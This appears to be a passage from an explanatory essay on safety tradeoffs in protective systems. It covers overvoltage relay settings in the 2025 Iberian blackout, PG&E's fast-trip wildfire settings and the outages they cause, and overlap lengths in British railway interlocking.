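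Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected. Grid operators could not see or control most systems below 1 MW, so the panel relied partly on data that two inverter manufacturers volunteered. In that data, rooftop systems tripped more as the transmission voltage rose. Houses that had been running on their own panels then drew power from the grid, which contributed to a 317 MW rise in the net demand of local networks. With more power used locally, some long-distance lines carried less and the voltage rose further. These trips may not have broken any rule, since Digital Substation reports that Europe still needs to require such small systems to stay connected during voltage disturbances.

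### Who chose the settings

Plant owners, or the engineers and manufacturers working for them, generally choose the settings of a plant's own relays. Some plants share a collector substation owned by a third company, whose relays can disconnect all of them. A household with solar panels probably relies on the settings the manufacturer or installer programmed into the inverter. The panel also found conventional power stations whose voltage support controls seemed to still be on the manufacturer's defaults. These controls affect how much a plant helps hold the voltage down, but they don't disconnect it.

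An owner who considers only the plant has good reason to choose a sensitive relay. Suppose a needless trip stops a 50 MW solar plant for an hour when electricity sells for €10 per megawatt-hour. The owner loses €500. If a missed overvoltage would do €1 million in damage, the owner's cost ratio is 2,000, and the relay should trip whenever the chance of damage is above 0.05%.

Suppose each needless trip also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a blackout that costs the public €1 billion. This adds €100,000 to the trip's expected cost. The ratio falls to about 10, and the relay should trip only when the chance of damage is above about 9%. These figures are invented, but they show how a relay's owner and the public can want very different settings. The gap is likely to be largest on sunny spring days, when electricity is cheap and a lightly loaded grid is prone to high voltage.

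The requirement to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV exists to protect the public from this difference in incentives, but it only works if someone checks the relays. EPRI (2025), a presentation by the Electric Power Research Institute, charts how many Spanish plants had tripped on overvoltage in earlier years and how many hours the voltage had exceeded 420 kV. The grid operator therefore had some warning that either the voltage or the settings needed attention.

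*Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) summarizes Bialek's analysis, which concludes that overvoltage relays were set too low and tripped plants unnecessarily. This is probably right for the settings that broke the requirements, but it is harder to judge for those that complied, because the published accounts don't establish how close the equipment was to damage.

### How much a longer delay would help

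Delaying a relay's trip gives the grid time to bring the voltage down, but leaves equipment exposed for longer. Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, studied this tradeoff using computer models of four power grids. They examined 549 combinations of a relay and a disturbance in which the voltage would reach the relay's setting. With a delay of one second, 255 of these needed no intervention because the voltage fell back in time. With delays of 20 milliseconds or less, each grid had between 6 and 15 trips that no control could have prevented after the disturbance, because the relay tripped before even the fastest device could act.

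In one simulation, a customer's disconnection pushed the voltage at a plant above its relay's setting. The relay tripped after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants then disconnected. When the researchers had plants absorb another 48 MVAr of reactive power soon after the disturbance, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped, and all ten plants stayed connected. Across 108 disturbances, such measures prevented all 1,363 trips that otherwise occurred during the two seconds simulated. The researchers chose grids with little margin. The method also assumes that plants can respond automatically within a tenth of a second, but Spanish plants with a fixed power factor did not respond to voltage.

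Longer relay delays alone might not have prevented the blackout. The voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The North American standard for solar and wind plants requires them to stay connected for only one second at that level. A relay with a one-second delay would have ridden through a short spike but still tripped during this rise. However, the early trips helped to cause the rise, so preventing them might have kept the voltage lower. The panel concluded that in the last 38 seconds only fast automatic voltage control could have limited the rise, because manual switching took too long.

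The overvoltage lasted 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage violation under the European scale for classifying grid incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds. That threshold may suit slow problems, but it excluded an overvoltage long enough to bring down two national grids.

### The dispute over the cause

The panel attributed the blackout to several causes rather than one. Its diagram of root causes includes the narrow voltage margin, the fixed power factor, weak voltage support from conventional power stations, the manual reactors and the loss of plants that had been absorbing reactive power. The diagram lists protection settings under the last of these. NERC had left relay settings off its list of causes for the 2003 North American blackout, partly because it did not look for causes beyond the first cascading trip. The European panel also examined the cascade, so it could include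 relay settings among the causes.

The panel says its report does not assign liability. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, but its 49 members included representatives of Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, and of the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Both had an interest in the outcome. The wide membership gave the panel expertise and access to data, but may also have made it harder for members to agree on a statement about blame.

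Red Eléctrica (2025) asked for a review of overvoltage settings in the networks that collect power from plants, to prevent "future incorrect disconnections". After the panel's report, the company said that "Red Eléctrica did not fail" and that none of its actions could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). In June 2025, a Spanish government committee had blamed insufficient voltage control, the oscillations and "apparently improper" disconnections of plants, as Enlit reported at the time.

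The generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, says in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation. Synchronous generation comes from conventional power stations, whose large rotating generators can adjust reactive power automatically. Serrano also accuses the operator of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage control.

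EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) supports much of this account. It describes frequent earlier overvoltages and disconnections as symptoms of a systemic voltage control problem, and notes that one power station became unavailable the night before and was not replaced on the day. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest generating companies, paid for the review, and Iberdrola supplied some of its data. EPRI states that its work was independent and assigns no blame. The panel's factual report confirms that the power station was unavailable, and adds that another unit covered for it overnight. In the morning, after security checks, Red Eléctrica decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

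The two sides' main claims are compatible, so both sides could be at fault. With better voltage control, the grid might never have reached the relays' settings, and plants with compliant settings might have stayed connected long enough to slow the voltage rise. The panel's simulations support the first claim more directly because they show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

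Three weeks later, on 18 May 2025, North Macedonia also had a blackout. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the grid had been running above its 420 kV limit, and that all the transformers between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped. The main failure there was exceeding the limit, whereas Spain's limit was too close to the voltage at which plants could disconnect.

### Recommendations and penalties

The panel wants Spain to apply the European limit of 420 kV, which would restore most of the missing margin. It also recommends that grid operators check the voltage thresholds and minimum delays in plants' relay settings, including those of the transformers in collector networks. It wants small solar systems to be able to stay connected through periods of high voltage, plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and shunt reactors to switch automatically.

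The panel also recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. This would reveal bad settings when a needless trip does little harm, instead of during a blackout. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

Penalties have been slow to arrive. In June 2026 the CNMC's president was about to leave office with unresolved cases that could bring up to €558 million in fines, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

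By 3 December 2026 the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines. They are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) adds that some cases may drop from serious to minor. Only three cases, against Redeia (Red Eléctrica's parent company), Iberdrola and ANAT, are classed as "very serious".

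A fine imposed only after a blackout gives an owner little reason to change a relay's setting. In the earlier example, a €600,000 fine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered adds an expected €60 to the €500 cost of a needless trip. For the owner, the relay should then trip when the chance of damage is above 0.056%, instead of 0.05%. A charge of €5,000 for every needless trip that breaks the requirements would raise the threshold to 0.55%. This is still far below the public's threshold of 9%, so the charge would have to be combined with direct checks of the settings.

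In November 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, cut the 2025 performance payment of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, by 84%, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The reasons included forecasting errors and a sharp increase in the use of gas-fired power to stabilize the grid. Gas-fired plants are expensive to run, but they can help control the voltage. If the regulator penalizes their cost without also crediting the reduced risk of a blackout, it gives the operator a reason to run fewer of them.

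## Fast-tripping power lines in California: outages against wildfires

When a branch falls across a power line, the electric arc can ignite dry grass in a fraction of a second. Since July 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for most of northern and central California, has set the protective devices on fire-prone lines to trip, or cut the power, much faster in dry conditions. The program is called Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS). Most of the lines are distribution lines, the smaller lines running from substations to homes, so a needless trip immediately cuts off customers' power, while a missed or slow trip can lead to a wildfire.

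### Why lines normally reclose

Most faults on overhead lines are brief, as when wind pushes two wires together or a branch brushes a wire and drops to the ground. Utilities install reclosers, switches that open when they detect a fault, wait a moment and close again. If the fault has gone, customers notice only a flicker. If it hasn't, the recloser repeats this once or twice more and then stays open until a crew arrives. Devices along the line have staggered delays, like the zones of a distance relay, so that the fewest customers lose power.

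Delaying a trip and reclosing the line both raise the risk of fire. Current keeps flowing into the fault during the delay, and each reclosing adds another burst. At a given current, a fault that lasts half a second releases five times as much energy as one that lasts a tenth of a second.

PG&E was already turning off automatic reclosing each fire season. Under EPSS, a device that detects a fault also shuts off the power within a tenth of a second, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's fact sheet *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2022). The devices open all three of a line's wires together. A blown fuse may open only one, and current from the other two can then flow back through customers' equipment into the broken wire. After a trip, a crew normally has to inspect the line before restoring power, so a branch that touches a wire for an instant can cause an outage of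 several hours.

### The daily decision

PG&E switches the settings on and off according to its Fire Potential Index, which estimates how likely a fire is to become large or catastrophic if one starts. The index has five levels, with cut-offs based on past fires (PG&E, 2021). The settings are on when the forecast is R3 or higher and off at R1 and R2. Meteorologists and operations staff make the decision once a day, and it normally holds for 24 hours. In October 2021, with heavy rain on the way, PG&E returned 166 of its 170 EPSS circuits to normal settings, then turned the EPSS settings back on for 40 of them a week later as the vegetation dried.

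Some evidence supports PG&E's choice of R3. The utility modelled 2,437 past fires larger than 100 acres, whatever their cause, and found that those at R3 or above accounted for 95% of the burned area and all of the deaths and destroyed buildings. An R3 cut-off therefore misses little of the damage, but it may not be the best cut-off. To choose between R3 and R4, PG&E would also need to know how much of the fire damage and how many of the outages occur on R3 days. PG&E understood that California's two other large utilities used fast settings mainly on days with an official fire-weather warning or similar conditions, which suggests that they gave more weight to avoiding outages.

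### How far ignitions fell

The usual measure of fire risk here is the "reportable ignition", a fire that involves a utility's equipment and spreads more than a metre. PG&E says these ignitions were 80% lower in 2021, 68% lower in 2022 and 65% lower in 2024 on lines with the settings. The 2022 and 2024 figures are relative to the 2018 to 2020 average. The 2024 figure, from PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2025), covers only conditions in which a fire was likely to be destructive.

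A wet year has fewer fires whatever a utility does, so PG&E adjusts for weather. It divides the number of ignitions in high-threat areas under conditions rated R3 or above by mile-days, which are the miles of line exposed to those conditions multiplied by the days of exposure. There were 3.23 ignitions per 100,000 mile-days in 2017, 0.93 in 2023 and 1.41 in 2024, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025). Filsinger, the consulting firm that monitors PG&E's safety under a CPUC-approved arrangement, did not independently confirm most of the figures PG&E supplied.

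The adjustment accounts for weather but not for other changes. The rate was already falling before EPSS began, while PG&E was spending more on wildfire prevention and had started shutting off lines before dangerous winds. The effect of EPSS estimated from a before-and-after comparison therefore includes any effect of this other work that appeared after 2020.

The 2021 launch allows a better comparison, because EPSS then covered only about 45% of the line miles in high-threat areas. Between 28 July and 17 October, reportable ignitions fell by 80% on circuits with the settings and by 46% across all high-threat areas, relative to the previous three years. If ignitions had previously been spread evenly by mile, they fell by about 18% on the other lines, which would mean the settings cut ignitions by about 76% relative to those lines. This supports a large effect, but the data covers less than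 twelve weeks. PG&E also chose which circuits to include, and if it picked those with the worst recent records, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

Large fires are too rare to show whether fast-tripping prevents them. PG&E's equipment started five fires of 100 acres or more in high-threat areas between 2018 and 2020, and three between 2023 and 2025.

### Outages on the same lines

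By late October 2021, EPSS had caused over 500 outages affecting more than 560,000 customers, according to a letter from the commission's president to PG&E (CPUC, 2021). About a third of the circuits had one outage or none, while 46 had five or more. Pioneer Community Energy's *Motion for Consideration of Fast Trip Program Rules in the De-Energization Rulemaking* (2022) reports that one circuit lost power 19 times in four months. Pioneer, a local public energy supplier, filed the motion with three similar suppliers and an association of rural counties.

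The motion cites a State Auditor figure of 17.5 hours for the average outage in 2021, while PG&E said that most lasted less than eight. A few very long outages could explain the gap. The 17.5 hours may also measure the time until the last customer's power was restored, even if most customers had it back sooner. Filsinger's later figures give the average time that each customer was without power. In the table, which covers January to July of each year, customer-hours are that average multiplied by the number of customers, with a household counted once for each time it lost power.

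| Year | Outages | Customers cut off | Average minutes without power | Customer-hours lost | Reportable ignitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 964 | 852,179 | 181 | 2.57 million | 17 |
| 2023 | 731 | 689,082 | 204 | 2.34 million | 7 |
| 2024 | 1,108 | 925,215 | 156 | 2.41 million | 22 |
| 2025 | 1,186 | 925,505 | 141 | 2.17 million | 10 |

PG&E's average customer was without power for 96 minutes in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024, excluding days with major events. That put PG&E in the worst quarter of US utilities. EPSS, the planned shutoffs and a shift of investment from reliability to fire prevention all contributed to the rise.

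### People who depend on powered equipment

EPSS outages come without the warning that lets people charge batteries or leave before a planned shutoff. By early November 2021, they had affected 13,914 customers in PG&E's Medical Baseline program, which is for people who need electricity for medical reasons. Only 14% of these customers had taken part in PG&E's programs for batteries, generators and other backup power. PG&E had designed those programs for planned shutoffs, and about a third of all customers affected by EPSS outages did not meet the usual conditions for taking part.

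Many rural homes also lose water because their wells use electric pumps. The motion describes a 71-year-old widow in the Santa Cruz Mountains hauling buckets to her house, a school that lost eight days of teaching, and a fire that began when a customer tried to run a generator. These press reports and anecdotes show what kinds of harm occurred but not how often.

The CPUC requires PG&E to report how many medical, well-water, school and hospital customers each outage affects, but not whether anyone was harmed. The count of well-water customers is also incomplete. According to PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026), the company knows which customers rely on a well only if they documented it when they applied for a generator rebate.

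### Customer-hours per ignition avoided

The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of how much supply was lost for each ignition avoided. If the settings prevented 65% of ignitions, the 22 that still happened between January and July were the remaining 35% of about 63, so EPSS avoided about 41. The 2.41 million customer-hours of lost supply come to about 59,000 per ignition avoided, equivalent to 1,000 households losing power for two and a half days. There were also 27 outages for each ignition avoided, so the settings were worthwhile only if an average ignition was at least 27 times as bad as an average outage.

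The result depends heavily on the 65% reduction. If the true reduction was 40%, the figure rises to about 164,000 customer-hours. But some of the outages would have happened under any setting, such as when a tree brought down a wire. PG&E could not identify a cause for 39% of the 2024 outages, and many of these were probably brief contacts after which a recloser would have restored power automatically. If the fast-trip setting caused only the outages with no identified cause, and they were of average size and length, the figure falls to about 23,000.

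The method can also make the program look less efficient in a year with few ignitions. There were only ten in the same months of 2025, and applying the 65% to them gives 117,000 customer-hours per ignition avoided, which would make the program half as efficient. But if lines without the settings would have started fires at the rate implied for 2024, EPSS avoided about 68 ignitions, at 32,000 customer-hours each. Which figure is closer depends on whether PG&E's lines were better protected in 2025 or the low count was luck.

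### Lives and lost supply in dollars

Since December 2022 the CPUC has required large utilities to express the benefits of safety spending in dollars. For deaths, they start from the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $13.2 million for 2023. For lost electricity, the standard tool is the Interruption Cost Estimate calculator, which draws on surveys of what outages cost customers.

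PG&E appears to place a high value on avoiding outages. When it calculated the benefits of new line sensors, it valued 12 million customer-minutes of avoided outage at $37.6 million, or about $188 per customer-hour, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). At that rate, the 59,000 customer-hours lost per avoided ignition cost about $11 million, a little less than the value of one statistical life.

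Most ignitions kill nobody and burn very little. Of the 414 reportable ignitions in high-threat areas from 2018 to 2020, three grew beyond 5,000 acres, or one in 138. If the same share of avoided ignitions would have grown that large, and only those fires mattered, EPSS would break even at about $1.5 billion of harm per fire. The true break-even figure is probably lower, because the settings are on when fires spread most easily. In 2017, one ignition in 20 grew that large, and at that rate the figure would be about $220 million.

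Actual fires fall both above and below these figures. The Sites fire of 2024 burned 19,195 acres without destroying a building or injuring anyone. The Camp Fire of 2018 killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. Preventing one fire like that would outweigh the harm from years of outages, but the Camp Fire began on a high-voltage transmission line, and EPSS covers relatively few of those.

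The cost of lost supply is just as uncertain. Pioneer Community Energy and its partners used the interruption calculator to estimate that the 2021 outages cost over $170 million. Given their assumptions about customers and duration, that is about $15 per customer-hour, a twelfth of the figure implied by PG&E's sensor calculation. The motion also cites average costs of $0.07 a minute for a household and $21 a minute for a small or medium business. At those rates, one business counts as much as 300 homes, and a home with a ventilator counts the same as any other home. Including the value of a statistical life could correct this, but only with an estimate of how many deaths the outages cause.

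### PG&E acted first

PG&E launched EPSS on 28 July 2021, two weeks after the start of the Dixie Fire, which state investigators later traced to a tree touching one of the company's lines. PG&E had a strong financial reason to prevent fires. California courts can make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns even if the utility was not negligent, and wildfire claims had driven PG&E into bankruptcy in 2019. Customers, however, bear most of the losses from an outage.

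That October the CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, wrote that PG&E appeared to have acted with "little forethought" about calibrating the settings, warning customers or protecting those with medical needs. She accepted that reducing fires was critical, but said the outages could be life-threatening for some customers. PG&E had two weeks to explain itself, and had to start reporting monthly on the outages and tracking the program's costs separately.

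In its reply, PG&E admitted that before the launch "we did not have an analysis on the potential reliability impacts". It said that extreme fire danger had required quick action, and that it had failed to warn customers adequately. It also reported that adjusting the devices had already returned outages to their earlier size and length. Later that month, however, it told customers that the settings had caused "more frequent, longer-duration outages", according to YubaNet's *PG&E reverts settings on fast trip feature* (2021). Both claims can be true if the improvement came late in the season.

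Pioneer and its partners, which filed the July 2022 motion, represented some of the communities that recent fires had hit hardest. They accepted fast settings in principle and did not ask the CPUC to stop EPSS, but they complained that nobody had weighed the harm from outages against the harm from wildfires. For planned shutoffs, the CPUC requires a utility to show that the danger it avoids outweighs the danger it creates, and to take all reasonable steps to reduce the effects. Pioneer and its partners argued that an outage is no less harmful to customers when a device makes the decision instead of a person. The state's wildfire safety office had examined EPSS only as a way to prevent fires, they said, and the CPUC had not reviewed whether it was reasonable overall.

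In response, a commissioner called a workshop on how utilities were handling the effects on customers, according to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Ruling Addressing July 12, 2022 Motion and Noticing Workshop*. The CPUC closed the wider proceeding on shutoffs in December 2024. PG&E's monthly report of August 2026 still cites Batjer's 2021 letter as the source of its reporting duties.

### How PG&E refined the settings

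The program has grown from 11,500 miles of line to 46,000, which serve about 2 million customers. PG&E began with generic fast settings and then calculated separate ones for each circuit, so that fewer customers lost power in each trip. From 2023 to 2025 it added 507 devices that divide lines into shorter sections, and thousands of guards to keep animals off the equipment. These measures reduce the harm of a needless trip without making the settings slower. The average EPSS outage in 2025 lasted 137 minutes per customer, against a target of 165, according to PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report*.

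A crew under pressure to improve outage figures might restore power faster by skipping part of an inspection. Filsinger Energy Partners checked about 20 of the quickest restorations for this, and all appeared to follow PG&E's rules. In a 2025 trial, PG&E let crews re-energize a line without the normal inspection if updated weather data showed that the fire risk had dropped since the morning's decision. Crews did this successfully 11 times.

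EPSS can also miss faults. A broken wire lying on dry ground may carry too little current for the device to detect, so PG&E has added software that checks for the electrical pattern of a fallen wire. The software tripped lines 217 times in 2025, and PG&E judged after inspection that 45 of those trips had probably prevented an ignition. That is about one in five, compared with a rough estimate of one in 27 for EPSS. The two figures come from different methods, but a detector designed for a specific hazard should cause fewer needless trips.

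In 2026 PG&E began testing even faster trips on ten circuits, only at R4 and above. Removing the deliberate delay shortens a fault from nine cycles of the current to four, or from 0.15 to 0.07 seconds, and cuts its energy by up to 55%. PG&E chose the test after reviewing 20 ignitions at R4 or above between 2022 and 2025, 11 of which involved devices with delays of more than 60 milliseconds. But the longest delays tend to be near substations, where fault currents are also strongest, so the delays may not fully explain those ignitions. PG&E recognizes that the faster trips could make outages worse, and is adding sensors and on-call staff for the test circuits.

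## Railway interlocking: collision risk against delay

A railway interlocking stops signallers from setting signals and points in conflicting ways. Points are the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. The logic may consist of sliding metal bars, relays or software. An interlocking acts needlessly when it holds back a train that could safely have gone on, and fails to act when it lets a train into danger. Engineers accept some risk of collision to save time or money when they decide how long to keep points locked, how much empty track to leave beyond a red signal and how much to spend on automatic brakes. This tradeoff can be hard to see because railways give far more weight to preventing danger than to avoiding delay.

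### Setting a route through a junction

To send a train approaching a junction onto a branch line, the signaller presses the buttons for that route. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in use, such as one for a train coming off the branch, then moves the points towards the branch and locks them. In the usual mechanism, a plunger holds a bar attached to the movable rails. Only a powered motor can withdraw the plunger, so a power cut leaves the points locked. Electrical contacts then confirm that the rails have moved all the way, because a half-moved rail could derail the train. *Fail Safe* (Hadaway, 1967), a paper by a London Transport signal engineer, describes this equipment and the other equipment discussed below.

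Next, the interlocking checks that the track is clear. Each section of track has a circuit that sends a small current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the interlocking treats the section as occupied. The signal can change from red only when the points are locked and every section of the route is clear.

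The points must then stay locked until the train has passed. If the signaller changes the signal back to red at the last moment, the driver may be unable to stop, so the interlocking holds the route for a fixed time. A long time holds up other trains, but a short one could release the points just as the train reaches them. *Overlaps (British Practice)* (Goldsbrough, 1968), a paper to the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, describes the same difficulty with a timer that locks points beyond a red signal. A timer long enough for a slow freight train to stop holds up trains with better brakes unnecessarily.

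The discussion printed with the paper describes a near miss involving such a timer. A passenger train was standing in a station with its engine already past a green signal. The signaller expected it to stay for ten minutes and put the signal back to red. The timer ran out as designed, and the signaller sent another engine across the junction. The passenger train's driver, who could not see the signal, then set off, and the other engine crossed just in front of the train.

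### Failing to red

Hadaway gives the relay in a track circuit as an example of fail-safe design. Current in the relay's coil holds up a metal arm. If a train arrives, a wire breaks or the power fails, the current stops, gravity pulls the arm down and the signal turns red.

To show how much depends on the arrangement, Hadaway drew a second circuit as a designer who cared only about saving electricity might. In it, current flows when a train is present or the signal has to be red. The two circuits behave identically when everything works, but a single broken wire in the second can leave the signal green with a train on the track ahead.

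The second circuit does have one advantage. If stray current leaks from a neighbouring circuit, it turns the signal red, whereas in the conventional circuit it could turn the signal green. Neither design is safe against every fault, so engineers have to judge which faults are most common. They choose a circuit that protects against broken wires and lost power, then use insulation, earthed cable sheaths and fuses to make stray currents rare.

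Railway engineers call a fault that leaves the system in a safe state a right-side failure, and one that leaves it in a dangerous state a wrong-side failure. In *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), the British safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), gives the Clapham Junction accident of December 1988 as its example of a wrong-side failure. An old wire that a technician had left connected at one end touched a relay and fed it current. The signal behind a stationary train therefore failed to turn red, and 35 people died in the collision that followed.

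Right-side failures carry risks too. ORR explains that when equipment fails and trains stop, staff use "degraded working", in which they move trains by following written procedures and talking to each other, with few engineering controls to catch a mistake. A needless red signal can therefore lead indirectly to a collision. J. W. Birkby made this point at the 1968 meeting and proposed three cheaper sets of equipment with majority voting, like the two-out-of-three arrangement for power line relays. B. H. Grose replied that three times as much equipment of lower quality would break down more often. ORR now encourages railways to monitor equipment so they can repair it before it fails, which should reduce both delays and degraded working.

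The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily anyone notices them. A signal stuck at red delays trains, so someone comes to fix it. A track circuit that misses a train may cause no visible trouble. ORR says that at many signal boxes, staff find out only if the signaller is looking at the right part of the panel, so the industry may be undercounting these failures. Banks have the opposite problem, since they usually hear about a missed fraud but not about a legitimate payment they blocked.

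### How much track to keep clear beyond a red signal

A driver who brakes slightly late will stop beyond the signal, so the interlocking normally also keeps clear a stretch of track past the signal, called the overlap. A longer overlap gives more protection, but it keeps other trains off more track, which increases the gap between trains and can block a junction. Goldsbrough, who worked for a signalling manufacturer, wrote that beyond a few basic rules, overlaps were "more a matter of opinion rather than regulation".

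The oldest rule required a quarter of a mile (440 yards), unless local instructions said otherwise. Nobody at the meetings knew for certain where this figure came from. J. S. S. Davis had searched for a written explanation and found none. Someone had told him that an express train needed 640 yards for an emergency stop and that its driver could see the signal from 200 yards away, so the train would stop 440 yards beyond the signal. At a second meeting in Glasgow, another engineer traced the figure to trials at Newark in 1875 and doubted that it had much to do with braking distances.

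For modern colour-light signals, British Railways had adopted much shorter overlaps of 200 yards for four-aspect signals (green, double yellow, yellow and red) and 300 yards for two- and three-aspect signals, adjusted for slopes. RSSB's *Overlaps* (1963), a catalogue entry for the standard then in force, reverses the two lengths. Goldsbrough's version is more plausible, because four-aspect signals usually warn the driver earlier, which reduces the need for a margin.

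Neither length would be enough to stop a fast train whose driver had missed the warnings. A heavily loaded train with worn brakes needed 2,230 yards to stop from 100 mph in normal braking. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, the same train could stop within a 200-yard overlap only if it passed the signal at about 30 mph or less. Goldsbrough wrote that full protection "could not be contemplated economically" because it would force trains too far apart.

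The paper doesn't quantify this loss of capacity, but a rough estimate is possible. A train at 100 mph takes about 42 seconds to cover the extra 2,030 yards, so each train would have to run at least 42 seconds further behind the one in front. If the signals otherwise allowed a train every two minutes (an invented figure), the line's capacity would fall from 30 trains an hour to 22.

To show that the shorter overlaps were safe, Goldsbrough cited 13 overruns that one region had reported over 12 months. Their average length was 112 yards, well within the standard. D. C. Webb then asked for the longest, since that was the one that could have caused an accident. It was 400 yards, twice the shorter standard overlap and 100 yards more than the longer one.

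The sample had other problems. Goldsbrough had started with about 16 overruns and removed three in which the driver had not seen the signal, because the overlap was meant to cover only misjudged braking. At the Glasgow meeting, an engineer reported that drivers had misread most of the signals passed at red at two Scottish installations the year before, so the excluded type of error was the main one there. Removing the three overruns lowered the average, but very short overruns often went unreported, which raised it.

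The paper had said the figures showed the overlaps to be "both appropriate and safe", but Goldsbrough called them a "casual observation", not research. The figures show that most reported misjudgements were small. To judge whether 200 yards was enough, British Railways would have needed to know how often trains went further, and how often another train was in the way when they did.

### London Transport's formula

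London Transport, which ran the Underground, calculated each overlap from the train's stopping distance. Beside each signal was a trainstop, an arm that rose when the signal was red and struck a valve on any train that passed, applying the brakes. The overlap had to be long enough for the train to stop after that, even from the highest speed it could reach at the signal. The formula was

length in feet = 4.34 × *V*² / (*n* ± *g*),

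where *V* is the speed in miles per hour, *n* is the braking force as a percentage of the train's weight, and *g* is the slope in per cent, added if the track rises and subtracted if it falls. For a train at 30 mph in a level tunnel, where *n* was 12, this gives

4.34 × 900 / 12 ≈ 326 feet,

or about 109 yards. On a 1% downhill slope it would be 355 feet.

These overlaps could be shorter than those of British Railways and still stop a train whose driver had collapsed, because Underground trains were slower and braked harder. On level track in the open, where London Transport used 10% to allow for wet rails, the formula gives an overlap of about 1,450 yards at 100 mph, roughly seven times the British Railways standard for four-aspect signals.

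The formula also contains judgements. The bare stopping distance has a factor of 3.34, and London Transport added 30% to allow for heavy loads and badly adjusted brakes. In the tunnel example, this margin makes up 75 of the 326 feet. Neither the paper nor the discussion explains why London Transport chose 30%. N. S. Hurford said that 10% was the normal braking figure and that London Transport relaxed it to 12% only in deep tunnels, where the rails and brakes would be dry.

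### What the engineers disagreed about

The London Transport engineers criticised main-line practice. V. H. Smith said that British Railways had no overlaps, only "overruns". He and Hurford objected most to shared overlaps, where two trains could approach each other towards red signals with only one overlap between them. London Transport always left room for both trains to overrun. Goldsbrough conceded that "halved" was a better word than "shared", but thought the arrangement acceptable at low speeds because a collision would require both drivers to overrun at the same moment.

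Smith and Goldsbrough also disagreed about moving points in an overlap while a train approached. British Railways allowed this if the points had time to finish moving and the other track was clear. Smith considered it dangerous, because points are most likely to stick just after they start to move. Goldsbrough answered that the practice had saved valuable minutes at Manchester Piccadilly, that the Ministry of Transport had accepted it, and that there was no record of a death directly caused by it. The lack of recorded deaths is weak evidence, because the accident would require an overrun and stuck points at the same time, and many years could pass without one even if the practice was riskier than it needed to be.

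Goldsbrough's general test was that an overlap should stop protecting a train only if at least two failures coincide. This is simpler than estimating probabilities, but it treats all pairs of failures alike. It also works best when the failures are independent. Wet leaves on the rails, for example, could make two approaching trains slide on the same morning, which is the case that a shared overlap does not cover.

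H. R. Broadbent questioned whether overlaps should cover only misjudged braking. Many main lines had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounded a warning in the cab and applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. Broadbent argued that a railway that had designed AWS for a driver who might be dead could not assume an alert driver when choosing overlaps. E. A. Rogers replied that a conscious driver would cancel the warning and take control, but could still misjudge the stop. Each was right about the driver he described, and the standard overlap suited Rogers's conscious driver who misjudged the stop.

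Others wanted to abolish overlaps. Davis thought that drivers with modern signals and AWS should stop at a red signal as reliably as they stop at the end of the line in a terminus. He said that removing overlaps would cut costs without reducing safety "in terms of business risk". American main lines already had no overlaps, but Goldsbrough had found that these lines allowed extra braking distance before the signal instead. British junctions were too close together to allow this.

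When A. E. H. Jeffries asked about level crossings a few feet beyond a signal, Goldsbrough said that for the purposes of an overlap, a level crossing "did not exist". A train that overran could therefore hit a car even though the interlocking had registered the overlap as clear. The official reasoning, as he understood it, was that drivers knew where the crossings were and took care.

### From standard lengths to risk assessments

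British Railways revised its overlap rule in 1978. RSSB's *Overlaps* (1978), the catalogue entry for the new version, records that the revision abolished the adjustment for slopes and allowed shorter overlaps for slower approaches. Removing the slope adjustment made the rule simpler but less closely matched to how trains brake. Later standards also recorded exceptions. RSSB's *GKRT0064 Iss 1* (2000) lists several, including a reduced overlap at one signal at Blackfriars in London. These exceptions are numbered, which at least makes them easy to find and question later.

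Network Rail, which runs Britain's main-line tracks and signals, sets the current rules in its *Signalling Principles Handbook* (2023). They list collisions with people using level crossings among the risks that overlaps should control, which reverses the position Goldsbrough described. The rules apply to new signalling and, where practicable, to alterations that appreciably change the risk, so many older layouts can keep their overlaps until they are rebuilt. ORR likewise treats new signalling schemes as a chance to deal with crossings that earlier designers ignored.

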